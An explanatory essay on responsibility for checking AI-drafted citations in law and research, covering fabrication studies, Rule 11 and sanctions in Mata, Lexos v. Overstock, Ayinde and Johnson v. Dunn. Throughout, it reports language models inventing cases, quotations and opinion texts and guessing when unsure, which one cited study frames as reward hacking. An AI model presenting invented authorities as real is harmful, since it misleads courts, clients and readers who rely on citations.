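# Who must verify AI output in professions that rely on citation

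## What checking a citation involves and what a signature promises

Lawyers, judges, researchers and consultants support what they write by citing sources, and their readers trust most of those citations without checking them. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, many of these professionals have drafted with large language models, programs that generate text by predicting what comes next. These programs sometimes produce fabricated citations, which refer to cases or papers that do not exist. They also misquote real sources or cite them for claims they do not support. Courts, bar authorities, publishers and archives have had to decide who is responsible for these errors, and they usually choose the signer, the person who vouches for the document by signing it or being named as its author.

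Judges in the United States decide cases partly by following earlier decisions, so a citation is part of the argument. It shows the judge that another court has already accepted a point, and where to read that decision. Judges would get through very few briefs if they had to redo the research behind each one. In scholarship, citations let researchers build on a result without repeating the experiment. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were to works that don't exist. The invented references also gave undeserved credit, disproportionately to scholars who were already prominent.

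Verifying a citation means checking that the source exists, that the writer has cited and quoted it correctly, and that it supports the claim. How much work this takes depends heavily on the kind of error.

### How a language model produces a false citation

A language model has no list of cases to consult unless someone connects it to a search tool. It generates a citation as it generates any other text, piece by piece, with each piece a likely continuation of what came before. Legal citations follow a rigid form. In *Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)*, the parties' names come first, then the volume, series and opening page of the printed reports, then the page that supports the point, then the court and year. A model that has learned this form can fill every slot with something plausible, whether or not the details are correct. The training text probably repeated the right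 combination many times for a famous case, but for an obscure one the model may have little more than the form to go on.

Experiments on academic references fit this account. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that in one earlier test, GPT-4o fabricated 28 to 29% of references on less familiar mental health disorders and 6% on major depression. Fabricated references tend to mix true and false parts, such as a real author with an invented title. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that kept the correct first author of a real paper and made up the co-authors.

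Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites earlier work by Kalai and colleagues, who argue that models guess when they don't know the answer because training and testing reward it. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than "I don't know". To test this with legal authority, Demir took a multiple-choice test in which a model picks what a cited case held, removed the correct holding from 1,670 questions, and added the option "none of these". Six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38 to 86% of those questions. Most of the six were small, cheap models running with as little reasoning as their settings allowed, so the strongest systems may do better.

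Asking for citations seems to increase fabrication. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), the fabrication rate on legal questions was 17.87% under a neutral prompt and 53.74% when the prompt called for citations. Part of the increase comes from models citing more when asked, and the neutral-prompt rate is low partly because the researchers could not check some legal citations. The higher rate is still the more relevant one for lawyers, because they ask for supporting cases.

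### Five ways a citation can be wrong

At Princeton, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sorted the errors they found in court filings into five kinds.

The most obvious citation error is citing a case that doesn't exist. In a Nevada federal case, a litigant without a lawyer cited a nonexistent case, "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". A database lookup catches most errors of this kind, but a failed lookup doesn't prove that a case is fake. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 citations from federal appellate briefs written before ChatGPT and found that 2,854 were missing from CourtListener, a free archive of US opinions. Most of the missing citations used the numbering of commercial databases. A checker who can't find a case in the free archive therefore has to search a paid service such as Westlaw before calling it fake.

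A citation has a mismatched case name when it pairs the name of one real case with the number of another. The plaintiff's lawyer in *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive* cited a Pennsylvania decision named *Tinch* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a federal case from New York. Someone who confirms only that the number leads to a real case will miss the error, so the checker also has to compare the names.

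Citations had wrong page numbers long before AI. A brief in *Gametek v. Zynga*, filed before ChatGPT existed, cited page 67 of the Supreme Court's *Benson* decision instead of page 68. A reader must open the case at the cited page to notice the error, and free copies often lack the official page numbers. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) found that language models checking citations miss wrong page numbers far more often than they miss wrong cases.

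Misquotation attributes words to a real opinion that do not appear in it. Verma reproduces an example in which a filing correctly cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a real decision from 2003, but quoted it as stating that "The duty to supervise is nondelegable," a sentence that is not in the opinion. (A nondelegable duty is one that a person still owes after giving the task to someone else.) A checker who has the full text can find the problem in seconds by searching for the exact words.

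Misrepresented content takes the most work to detect. A defense lawyer in *Jakes v. Youngblood* cited a Pennsylvania case, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for the rule that a defamation plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of the statement. The case is real, but the opinion contains nothing on the point. Looking up the citation won't reveal that, so someone has to read the opinion and judge whether it supports the sentence in the brief. Some of these judgments are borderline. When a second expert reviewed 40 of the misrepresentations that Liu and colleagues had constructed for a test, the two experts agreed on 95%.

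A citation can pass all five checks and still rely on law that is no longer current. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, examined 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that about half cite law that the legislature has since amended or repealed. Lawyers check for this separately, and CourtListener has no information on whether a precedent is still good law.

### What Rule 11 requires

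Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11, a lawyer or self-represented litigant who signs and presents a paper to a US federal trial court certifies several things to the best of their knowledge, information and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Under Rule 11(b)(2), the signer certifies that each legal contention in the paper either has support in existing law or rests on a "nonfrivolous argument" for changing that law or making new law.

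The Supreme Court held in *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991) that the standard is objective. A judge compares the signer's checking with what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances, so a lawyer's sincere belief that ChatGPT's cases were real is not a defense by itself.

Rule 11(b)(2) doesn't mention citations, which leaves a small gap because a legal contention can be sound even when the case cited for it is fake. The federal appeals court in New York closed most of that gap in *Park v. Kim* (2024), after a lawyer cited a non-existent case that ChatGPT had supplied. The court held that Rule 11 requires lawyers, at a minimum, to "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of, the legal authorities" they rely on. It referred the lawyer to its grievance panel. Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, later cited *Park*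 when describing fabricated material in a brief as an abuse of the judicial process. The *Park* minimum is practical because a lawyer who tries to read a fabricated case discovers the problem immediately, and one who is reading a real case has the text open for the remaining checks.

Lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI, as the Nebraska Supreme Court repeated in *State v. Smith*, decided on December 4, 2026. A lawyer's brief had cited two fictitious cases. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the lawyer denied using generative AI to write the passage and could not explain where the cases came from. The court never determined their origin. It removed the citations and the arguments built on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel.

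### Mata v. Avianca

The first well-known case came from New York in 2023. Lawyers at Levidow, Levidow & Oberman were opposing a motion to dismiss their client's injury claim against the airline Avianca. Their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT. Their submission cited at least six decisions that do not exist, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, while Elrod counts seven. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, listed a real judge on its panel and had a reporter citation that led to a different case.

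When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the firm stood by them and submitted what it presented as copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned the two lawyers and their firm with a $5,000 penalty and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, and much of his reasoning concerned what they did after the cases were questioned. *Mata* is therefore weaker authority than its fame suggests on how a court should treat a lawyer who only failed to check the citations and admits it at once.

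People discussing *Mata* tend to conflate who must check, who can check most easily, and who bears the consequences when nobody does. The duty clearly fell on the lawyers who put the document before the court. The drafter can usually check most easily, because the drafter knows what each case is supposed to prove and should already have it open. But this firm had poor access to federal cases, and any lawyer with a full Westlaw account could have checked the list faster. Better software or free archives could change who can check most easily without changing who has the duty to check.

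Avianca's lawyers and the court spent time looking for decisions that did not exist. The $5,000 penalty went to the court. Legal publishers also had to correct their databases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Judge Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling as an exhibit, and that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases, both briefly loaded its full text with working links. Liu and colleagues write that when filers do not verify, the work generally passes to opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges, who are badly placed to do it. A sanction shifts some of that burden back to the signer, but only after someone else has found the error.

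### How often models get citations wrong

How much work this creates depends on the error rate. Liu and colleagues reconstructed 92 prompts that could have produced filings in which courts had found AI fabrications. They gave the prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT, each the default free version in its day. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked against CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if the name did not match the reference. They did not count misquotations or misrepresented holdings, so the results are a lower bound on errors.

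GPT-3.5 got about 25% of its citations wrong. The error rate fell to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, including less famous ones, which are harder to check.

Small error rates add up over a whole brief. If each citation is false with probability *p*, independently of the others, a brief with 20 citations has a 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰ chance of containing at least one false citation. That chance is about 22% when *p* is 1.23% and about 74% when *p* is 6.57%. For a 95% chance of a brief with no false citations, *p* would have to be below roughly 0.26%. Independence is a simplification, since errors probably cluster in obscure areas of law, which would mean fewer affected briefs but more errors in each.

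All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best 2026 models look far better on the nearest available test. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 33 models answer questions about Thai law from memory and checked every statute section they cited. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra each invented 0.2%. At that rate, about 4% of briefs with 20 citations would contain a false one. The weakest open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, invented 53%.

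These figures don't apply directly to American case law. Statute sections are numbered in order, so a guessed section number often exists, whereas a guessed volume and page will rarely match a guessed case name. References to papers remain much less reliable. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* reports fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate across all responses, but it answered only about half the time.

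Checking that a citation exists is also the easy part of verification. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) classed only 1.6% of 5,140 citations from 15 models as non-existent, but 45.2% as pointing to a real provision that did not support the claim. The best model, GPT-5.4, got 90.3% of its citations right. On that evidence, a signer who checks only that each reference exists would miss nearly all of the errors.

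### What the public count leaves out

Most figures on the problem in court come from a database that Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, began in April 2025. It held 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026), up from 712 in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). Charlotin includes a case when a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on material invented by AI. He makes some exceptions, at his discretion, for decisions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Many cases here, too, involve real sources. Of the 2,203 matters in the October 2026 version, Demir counts 933 in which someone cited a real authority for something it does not support.

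The database leaves out accusations on which no court has ruled and fake citations that have nothing to do with AI. It also cannot include errors that nobody noticed or that the parties corrected before a judge wrote about them. UNC Law Library makes the same point about commercial databases, where a case appears only if someone got caught and the court reported it. Coverage is best for the United States because its court records are easier to search. Robert quotes Charlotin as saying of the total, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." He may be right, but we can't tell from the total because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-drafted citations or how many of those a lawyer checked before signing.

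## Lexos Media v. Overstock: five lawyers sign and none checks

Court records rarely show who checked a brief before it reached the judge. *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* is an exception, because Judge Julie Robinson of the US District Court for the District of Kansas made all five lawyers named on two briefs explain their parts under penalty of perjury. One had added ChatGPT's research without checking it, and the other four hadn't checked it either. On February 2, 2026, Robinson found that all five had violated Rule 11, but she gave them very different penalties.

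Lexos owns patents on modifying the image of a cursor on a website, and it sued the retailer Overstock for infringement. Lexos's technical expert, Samuel Russ, used only the first half of the agreed definition of "cursor image". In June 2025, Overstock asked the court to exclude his testimony. It also asked the court to rule in its favor without a trial, because Lexos had no other technical expert opinion. Lexos needed legal authority that an incomplete definition should be raised in cross-examination and doesn't justify excluding the expert. Its responses to the two motions were due on July 7.

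### How the citations got into the briefs

The main drafter was Sandeep Seth, a patent lawyer with more than thirty years' experience and a very small firm in Houston. His mother and aunt were both gravely ill, and both died within weeks of the filing. *Response to Show Cause Order* (Cooper, Joe et al., 2026) includes sworn statements in which Seth reproduced his ChatGPT prompts. He first asked it to argue for keeping the expert report, using Kansas federal cases and decisions of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent disputes. For the second draft, he asked it to take "the role of a judge" and write an order denying Overstock's motion, with supporting cases. He thought this would bring up the most relevant decisions. Both prompts specified the conclusion and asked for law to support it, and ChatGPT supplied law much more favorable than the real cases. Seth said he had meant to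 check the results before filing.

Robinson listed eleven errors in the response about Russ. These three came from the first prompt:

- *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, supposedly a 2020 decision of the same Kansas court, does not exist. Its case number belongs to a Social Security appeal over which Robinson herself had presided.
- *AVM Technologies v. Intel* appeared as a 2019 Federal Circuit decision. The real decision came from a Delaware trial court in 2013, and the judge there had excluded both of the experts in dispute.
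- *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan* is a real Federal Circuit decision, but the brief quoted a sentence from it that does not exist, on why an expert's incorrect definition should not lead to exclusion. A footnote on the very page that the brief cited upholds the exclusion of expert evidence because it rested on an impermissible definition.

Checking whether each case existed at the given reference would have exposed *Hockett* and *AVM*. Someone would have had to read the opinions to find the other nine errors, in which the brief misquoted real cases or cited them for points they do not support.

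None of the five lawyers checked the citations. Michael Doell, an associate at Buether Joe & Counselors, the Dallas firm running the case, had drafted other parts of the response on summary judgment (Overstock's request to win without a trial). He added exhibit numbers to Seth's draft and suggested small typographical changes. Christopher Joe, the firm's managing member and the lead lawyer, and Kenneth Kula, a senior counsel there, read neither brief. Kula was abroad on a family vacation when the briefs were filed.

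The fifth lawyer, David Cooper of Topeka, was local counsel, meaning a lawyer admitted in the court who signs and files for colleagues from elsewhere. He received both drafts on the day they were due and read them in full. He didn't look up the citations because, he told the court, none of them "drew my attention". He had spotted and corrected an incomplete citation in an earlier brief, but ChatGPT's citations were complete and looked normal, so careful reading was unlikely to reveal a problem.

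Overstock's lawyers found the errors and attached a table of them to their reply. Eight days later, Lexos asked permission to file a corrected brief. Robinson took up the request after several months and refused to let Lexos replace the bad citations with new authority. It could file only a version with the bad citations removed, which left three case citations. Only Seth had offered an explanation by then, so she issued a show-cause order requiring all five lawyers to explain why the court should not sanction them.

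### Why all five violated Rule 11

The briefs clearly fell short of Rule 11, since an invented case or quotation is not existing law. Robinson reasoned that each lawyer who signs a brief personally promises that he has inquired into the law. She therefore had to decide whether each of the five had made a reasonable inquiry, and all five had admitted that they verified nothing.

Seth's colleagues replied, in effect, that the research was his job. Robinson answered that the duty cannot be delegated, citing the Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group*. In that case a trial judge had penalized a law firm for papers that one of its partners signed, and the Supreme Court held that Rule 11, as then worded, allowed a penalty only against the partner. It reasoned that a signer vouches that he has applied his own judgment to the paper, which no partner or trusted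 subordinate can do for him. Rulemakers made firms jointly responsible in 1993, but the signer's personal duty remained.

This reasoning also applies beyond AI. Robinson relied on *Dehghani v. Castro*, a 2025 New Mexico case in which opposing counsel could not find many of the decisions cited. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) reports that the lawyer, who said he lacked time for the project, had used a company called LAWCLERK to find a contract attorney. The court held that he had delegated his duties and then failed to review the work properly before signing it.

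All five Lexos lawyers stressed that they had not meant to deceive anyone. Robinson accepted this but found that it did not affect whether they had violated Rule 11, because the rule's standard is objective.

This part of her reasoning holds in Kansas but might not hold everywhere. When a judge starts sanctions proceedings on her own initiative, the lawyers may have no chance to withdraw the filing first. In that situation, the federal appeals court in New York requires a finding of bad faith, and the one on the West Coast ordinarily reserves sanctions for conduct close to contempt of court. Robinson acknowledged both positions in a footnote but followed decisions from her own region. In New York, the four lawyers who didn't know about ChatGPT would probably have had a good defense to sanctions under Rule 11.

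Robinson's answer to Joe and Kula was that if they weren't going to review the briefs, "they did not have to sign the documents." A federal filing needs only one lawyer's signature, and Seth was going to sign anyway.

Cooper had less choice. The Kansas court's rules require a local lawyer to sign whatever a visiting lawyer signs, and visiting lawyers cannot use the electronic filing system. If he had refused to sign on July 7, Lexos would have had to find another local lawyer that day or ask for an extension. Robinson thought Cooper's position made the duty to check more important. The same rule requires local counsel to "participate meaningfully" in the case, and a local lawyer's name gives a filing credibility with the court, which has no basis if that lawyer checks nothing.

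### What each lawyer paid

Rule 11 limits a sanction to what is enough to deter the lawyer, and others in a similar position, from doing the same again. Robinson also had to weigh each lawyer's relative fault. She publicly admonished all five and added these penalties:

| Lawyer | Part in the two briefs | Further penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Seth | Put in ChatGPT's citations unchecked | $5,000; lost permission to appear in the court; must report himself to state disciplinary authorities and file his firm's checking procedures |
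| Kula | Read neither brief | $3,000 |
| Joe | Led the case; read neither brief | $3,000; must file checking procedures for his firm |
| Cooper | Read both and filed them without checking citations | $1,000 |
| Doell | Drafted other sections; made minor edits to Seth's draft | None |

Robinson was sympathetic about Seth's family, but pointed out that he could have asked for more time or told one of his colleagues that he needed help. She also faulted him for using a tool he admitted he did not understand. She objected to his claim that people had written about 95% of the brief, because ChatGPT had supplied all the citations except generic ones on the standard for expert evidence, and the citations it supplied were the part that directly addressed Overstock's motion.

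Seth had promised never to use AI to find cases again. Robinson called this insufficient, because a lawyer who gives up ChatGPT can still file unchecked citations from another source. After the ruling, Seth took a position closer to hers, saying in Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026) that firms should not research case law with AI "without strict independent verification policies in place".

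Kula and Joe argued that their firm banned AI and that they had no reason to suspect Seth of using it. Robinson replied that the ban did not cover outside co-counsel and did nothing to verify a brief. She also noted that neither man accepted responsibility for signing or showed remorse.

Robinson found that Doell had violated the rule but imposed no sanction beyond a public admonishment. Under the objective standard, he was in violation because he signed without inquiring into Seth's authorities, and an inquiry would have turned up the errors. His place in the team affected only the penalty. His superiors had told him not to review the substance of Seth's work, Seth had thirty years' experience, and neither senior lawyer at the firm was supervising the filing. Robinson wrote that they had put him in "an untenable position". She thought the admonishment was enough to deter him, and expected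 the procedures she had ordered from Joe to keep him out of the same position in future.

Cooper's fine was the smallest. Robinson gave weight to Cooper's apology, his firm's new policies, and his decision to take no new work for twelve months as sponsoring or local counsel for visiting lawyers. But in his declaration Cooper still maintained that relying on Seth and Doell had been reasonable, and he proposed a public reprimand if the judge thought any sanction necessary.

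His $1,000 was lower than the $3,000 for Kula and Joe partly because he at least read the briefs, but contrition seems to have mattered too. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a Wyoming case that Robinson cited, the drafter paid $3,000 and the other signers $1,000 each.

The fines went to the court, and Overstock, whose lawyers had found the errors, received none of the money. A judge who acts on her own initiative under Rule 11 cannot order one side to pay the other's legal fees.

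### How other courts have treated local counsel

Several other courts have faced the same division of work. In *Versant Funding LLC v. Teras*, a 2025 federal case in Florida, a visiting lawyer used AI to prepare a response, local counsel filed it without checking the citations, and both signed it. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, both sides divided the work this way. Reason's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides* recounts that out-of-state lawyers drafted each party's briefs and that each party had local counsel. The US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi sent its show-cause order to all four lawyers.

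Courts differ more over the penalty than over the duty. In January 2026, Judge Mark Kearney of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) sanctioned two lawyers, Yen-Yi Anderson and her local counsel, Goldin, over memoranda they had filed for the company IBSpot.com. The memoranda contained at least eight false citations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). Anderson must pay $4,000 to a legal services nonprofit. Goldin was not fined, but must send the decision and his firm's AI policy to a local group of intellectual property lawyers. eDiscovery Today's *Case Citation Hallucinations Lead to Different Sanctions for Each Lawyer* (2026) attributes the difference to how they responded: one blamed the schedule and fired a law clerk, while the other promptly admitted the error and took a course on the ethics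 of using AI.

A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct over AI-generated authorities in a brief, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but spared the local counsel, who said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. Cooper, who had done much the same in Kansas, paid $1,000.

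The Delaware outcome is a little surprising given how much that court depends on local lawyers. IP/DE, a blog on patent litigation in Delaware, calls the court's local-counsel requirement the strictest its writer knows of, since a Delaware lawyer has to file every paper. A local lawyer who admits his mistake may need no fine to change his habits. Cooper told the Kansas court that its show-cause order had been enough to deter him, and by then a Topeka newspaper had named him and his firm. But Rule 11 sanctions are also meant to deter other lawyers, and those who read that Delaware let local counsel off may conclude that a late draft and an apology will protect them.

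Judges have good reason to give some credit for candor, because it gets errors corrected sooner. In August 2026, Choe-Groves, in *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc.*, declined to sanction a lawyer whose AI-drafted brief proposed wrong definitions of patent terms. He had told his opponent about the mistake when he discovered it, and the two sides then informed the court. The brief contained no fabricated cases, and Choe-Groves contrasted the lawyer's conduct with that of the lawyers in *Mata*, who stood by their fabricated cases. Seth and his colleagues acknowledged their errors only after Overstock pointed them out.

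### Should every signer be liable?

The best argument for holding all five responsible is that any one of them could have stopped the errors. *Liquid Dynamics* was in every legal database, and the cited page contradicted the brief. If only the drafter were liable, the others could sign at no risk, and the judge would learn nothing from four more signatures. Holding everyone liable also gives lawyers like Joe and Kula a reason to leave their names off papers they haven't read.

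Doell's position is the strongest objection. An associate may damage his career by insisting on rechecking a senior lawyer's research, and may damage it more by refusing to sign. Robinson took this into account in the penalty, but Doell still has a published finding against him, which could matter more to a junior lawyer than a $1,000 fine. Excusing associates altogether, however, would remove the duty from the people who usually do the detailed work on a brief. Doell could also have told Joe that no one at the firm had checked Seth's cases. A firm could protect its associates by keeping them off the signature block unless they had reviewed the whole brief.

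Another fair objection is the cost of paying several lawyers to do the same check. If a brief has 20 citations and each takes ten minutes to verify, one full check takes three hours and twenty minutes, and five take nearly seventeen hours. Whether the extra checks are worth it depends on how independent they are.

Suppose three reviewers each check every citation independently and catch 80% of the errors. An error gets through only if all three miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. But if each assumes the other two have checked, nobody looks up the cases and every error gets through, as happened in Lexos with five signers.

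If each of the three reviewers properly checks only half of the briefs, chosen at random, each catches 40% of errors on average, and 21.6% (0.6³) get past all three. That is slightly worse than the 20% missed by a single reviewer who knows the job is theirs and checks every brief.

Each additional reviewer also catches far fewer errors. The first independent reviewer removes 80% of the errors, the second another 16% and the third 3.2%, while a fourth and fifth together would remove only about 0.8%. Even that is optimistic, because reviewers tend to miss the same things. If all five Lexos lawyers had checked only whether each case existed, they would all have missed the same nine errors.

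So the calculation supports one or two thorough checks by people who know they are responsible, and gives little reason for all five signers to repeat the work. This is compatible with holding everyone liable if the remaining signers can satisfy their duty by confirming who did the check and what it covered, but whether they can is unsettled. Robinson quoted *Wadsworth* for the point that "blind reliance on another attorney can be" a violation, which seems to leave some room for reliance that isn't blind. *Park v. Kim* leaves less room, because it requires lawyers at a minimum to read the authorities they rely on. Cooper would have failed even the more lenient standard, because when he signed his declaration almost six months after the filing, he still did not know what process, if any, Seth or Doell had used to check the citations.

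The weakest objection is that drafts arrive late. Cooper had only hours, but the team knew about the deadline in advance and no one had asked for an extension. Accepting a late draft as an excuse would give visiting lawyers less reason to send their work early and local counsel less reason to demand it. A local lawyer can arrange at the outset to get the draft two days before it is due.

Cooper told the court that he would not sign another firm's brief again without fully checking its citations. Since July 2025 he has looked up each one himself, used a Westlaw tool that compares citations and quotations with their sources, or done both. His firm also plans to make outside lawyers disclose any use of generative AI. Disclosure would have helped in *Lexos* only if Seth had said he used ChatGPT, but a proper citation check would have found the errors either way.

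## Ayinde, Johnson v. Dunn and Deloitte: what firms and their leaders owe

Judge Robinson penalized the Lexos lawyers as individuals and involved their firms only by ordering Seth and Joe to file checking procedures. But whether anyone in a firm checks citations depends heavily on the people who run it, because they assign the work, set internal deadlines and decide whether a junior lawyer can question a partner's research. Courts in London and Alabama had considered the role of firm leaders in the summer of 2025. The same year, Deloitte Australia had to answer for false references in a report to the government, which it had a contractual duty to get right.

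### Ayinde and Al-Haroun

In England, solicitors deal with the client and run the case, while barristers usually draft the legal arguments and present them in court. Each can easily assume that the other has checked the citations. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey and Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), the High Court ruled on two cases in which nobody had done so.

Frederick Ayinde wanted Haringey council to house him while it reviewed a decision that he was not in priority need. His barrister, Sarah Forey, was still in pupillage, the training period for new barristers. She cited five cases that do not exist in her written grounds. One of them, *El Gendi v Camden*, had the number of a real decision about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the Housing Act requires a council to house someone during a review, but under the section she cited, a council only "may" do so.

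The council's solicitor wrote in early February 2025 that he could not find the cases, and two weeks later that they did not exist. Haringey Law Centre, the charity that had hired Forey, kept asking her for copies and never got them. Its chief executive, the solicitor Victor Amadigwe, eventually approved a reply Forey had drafted, which dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". He changed only "me" and "I" to "we". A judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each under a wasted costs order, which makes lawyers pay for expense that their improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct has caused someone else.

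In the second case, Hamad Al-Haroun was suing Qatar National Bank for £89.4 million. He and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, put 45 citations before the court, 18 of them to cases that do not exist. One fabricated decision was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, who was deciding the application. Many of the real cases did not contain the words quoted from them or support the points they were cited for. Al-Haroun had done the research himself, partly with AI tools, and Hussain had copied it into his own witness statement without checking it. The High Court called it "extraordinary" that a lawyer had relied on his client for legal research.

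A barrister had also seen Al-Haroun's papers. He advised against making the application but apparently didn't point out the fake cases. The High Court did not refer him to his regulator, noting that he had not put the material before the court and seemed to have had no further involvement.

Forey denied using AI, and nobody established where her cases came from. The judges thought she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI, in which case her sworn denial was false. Either would be contempt of court. They decided not to start proceedings, partly because she was so inexperienced and partly because a case against her alone could not deal with possible failings by the people who had trained her, supervised her and given her the work. Forey said that nobody had checked any of her written work in the second half of her pupillage. Her chambers, the office that barristers share, disputed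 that she had lacked supervision. The court asked the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, to look into it.

### What the High Court demanded of leaders

English judges can respond to false citations by criticizing the lawyer publicly, ordering payment of costs, striking out the case or referring the lawyer to a regulator. Contempt of court carries up to two years in prison, but the lawyer must have known that the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true, so carelessness isn't enough. In the worst cases a judge can refer the case to the police, since deliberately deceiving a court to interfere with justice is a crime with a maximum sentence of life in prison. The High Court said that criticism alone will rarely be sufficient. By that standard, the associate in *Lexos* was treated leniently, receiving only a public admonishment.

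The judges then demanded "practical and effective measures" from people with leadership responsibilities, such as managing partners and heads of chambers, to ensure that everyone providing legal services understands and meets their duties when using AI. At future hearings of this kind, the court will ask whether leaders have done this. Doughty Street Chambers' *Is Your Firm or Chambers Ready?* warned that supervisors could now face consequences themselves.

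It is hard to tell how much this adds in practice, because the court did not specify what measures would be enough. It also penalized nobody for failing as a leader. Amadigwe came closest, since he ran the law centre, which admitted it had never checked citations from barristers. But the court referred him to the Solicitors Regulation Authority over his handling of the council's letters and his choice of such an inexperienced barrister. He has since told his staff to check every citation from a barrister. A managing partner can give employees the same order, but a head of chambers has less power to do so because most barristers are self-employed.

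The High Court had good reason to ask for more than warnings. The Bar Standards Board had written about *Mata* in October 2023, the Solicitors Regulation Authority had warned about false AI output that November, and the Bar Council had told barristers in January 2024 to verify what language models produce. The judges concluded that publishing guidance is "insufficient" on its own and asked the professional bodies to consider urgently what else to do.

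So far, the main proposals have come from the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales. It had decided to set up a working group in January 2025, before *Ayinde*, according to its *Use of AI in preparing court documents*. The group's final report, published in October 2026, makes 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. None would make lawyers declare generally that they had used AI to draft their arguments. Lawyers would remain responsible for the accuracy of the documents. Most respondents to the consultation had wanted this, according to the law firm Weightmans (2026).

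The Council would be stricter about evidence. Witnesses of fact would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements, because those statements should be in their own words. Expert witnesses could use AI for substance but would have to disclose it in enough detail for the other side to test their conclusions.

For lawyers, Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) describes proposals for joint guidance from the regulators, training on responsible AI use, and a practice direction (a formal supplement to the court rules) setting out existing duties and sanctions in one place. This is a modest response to a judgment that had just found guidance inadequate. The proposals still seem right to leave out a general AI declaration, because disclosure does not replace checking here, just as it did not in *Lexos*.

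### Johnson v. Dunn

Haringey Law Centre was an overstretched charity with no checking procedure. Butler Snow, the defence firm in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), is large and American, and had warned its lawyers about AI two years before they filed false citations generated by ChatGPT. It was defending Jefferson Dunn, a former head of Alabama's prisons, in a lawsuit brought by Frankie Johnson, a prisoner. In May 2025, the firm filed two motions about the exchange of evidence before trial, and Johnson's lawyers found that five of the citations in them were false.

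A senior member of the team introduced the errors. William Cranford drafted the motions and sent them to his supervisors. Matthew Reeves, a partner, added citations from ChatGPT without checking them. Cranford, who did not normally check citations that a supervisor had added, corrected the typography and filed the motions. William Lunsford, the partner who led the practice group, didn't read the first motion. He skimmed the second on a Sunday night, looking mainly at the facts and headings, and approved it within about fifteen minutes. He expected whoever added a citation to have checked it.

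Judge Anna Manasco could not use Rule 11 because it excludes motions about the exchange of evidence, a gap she thought was probably unintended. Alabama's rule of professional conduct on candor was also a poor fit, because it forbids only knowingly false statements. She relied instead on the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which requires bad faith or its equivalent. She found that all three lawyers had met this standard by making no effort to check the citations, even though Cranford and Lunsford did not know ChatGPT had been used.

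Two other Butler Snow lawyers were not sanctioned. One was an associate who had been emailed the drafts but had not worked on them, and the other's name was in the signature block by mistake. Kula had to pay in *Lexos* for signing briefs he hadn't read, but that was under Rule 11, and Manasco saw no evidence that the associate had authorized anyone to use his signature.

Manasco reviewed earlier cases in which lawyers had paid between $500 and $5,000, and decided that another fine would be too weak. If fines and embarrassment worked, she wrote, "there would not be so many cases to cite." I don't find this convincing, because the number of cases would rise with the use of AI even if fines deterred many lawyers. Her reasoning would also imply that her own sanction has failed, since Charlotin's count more than tripled between December 2025 and November 2026.

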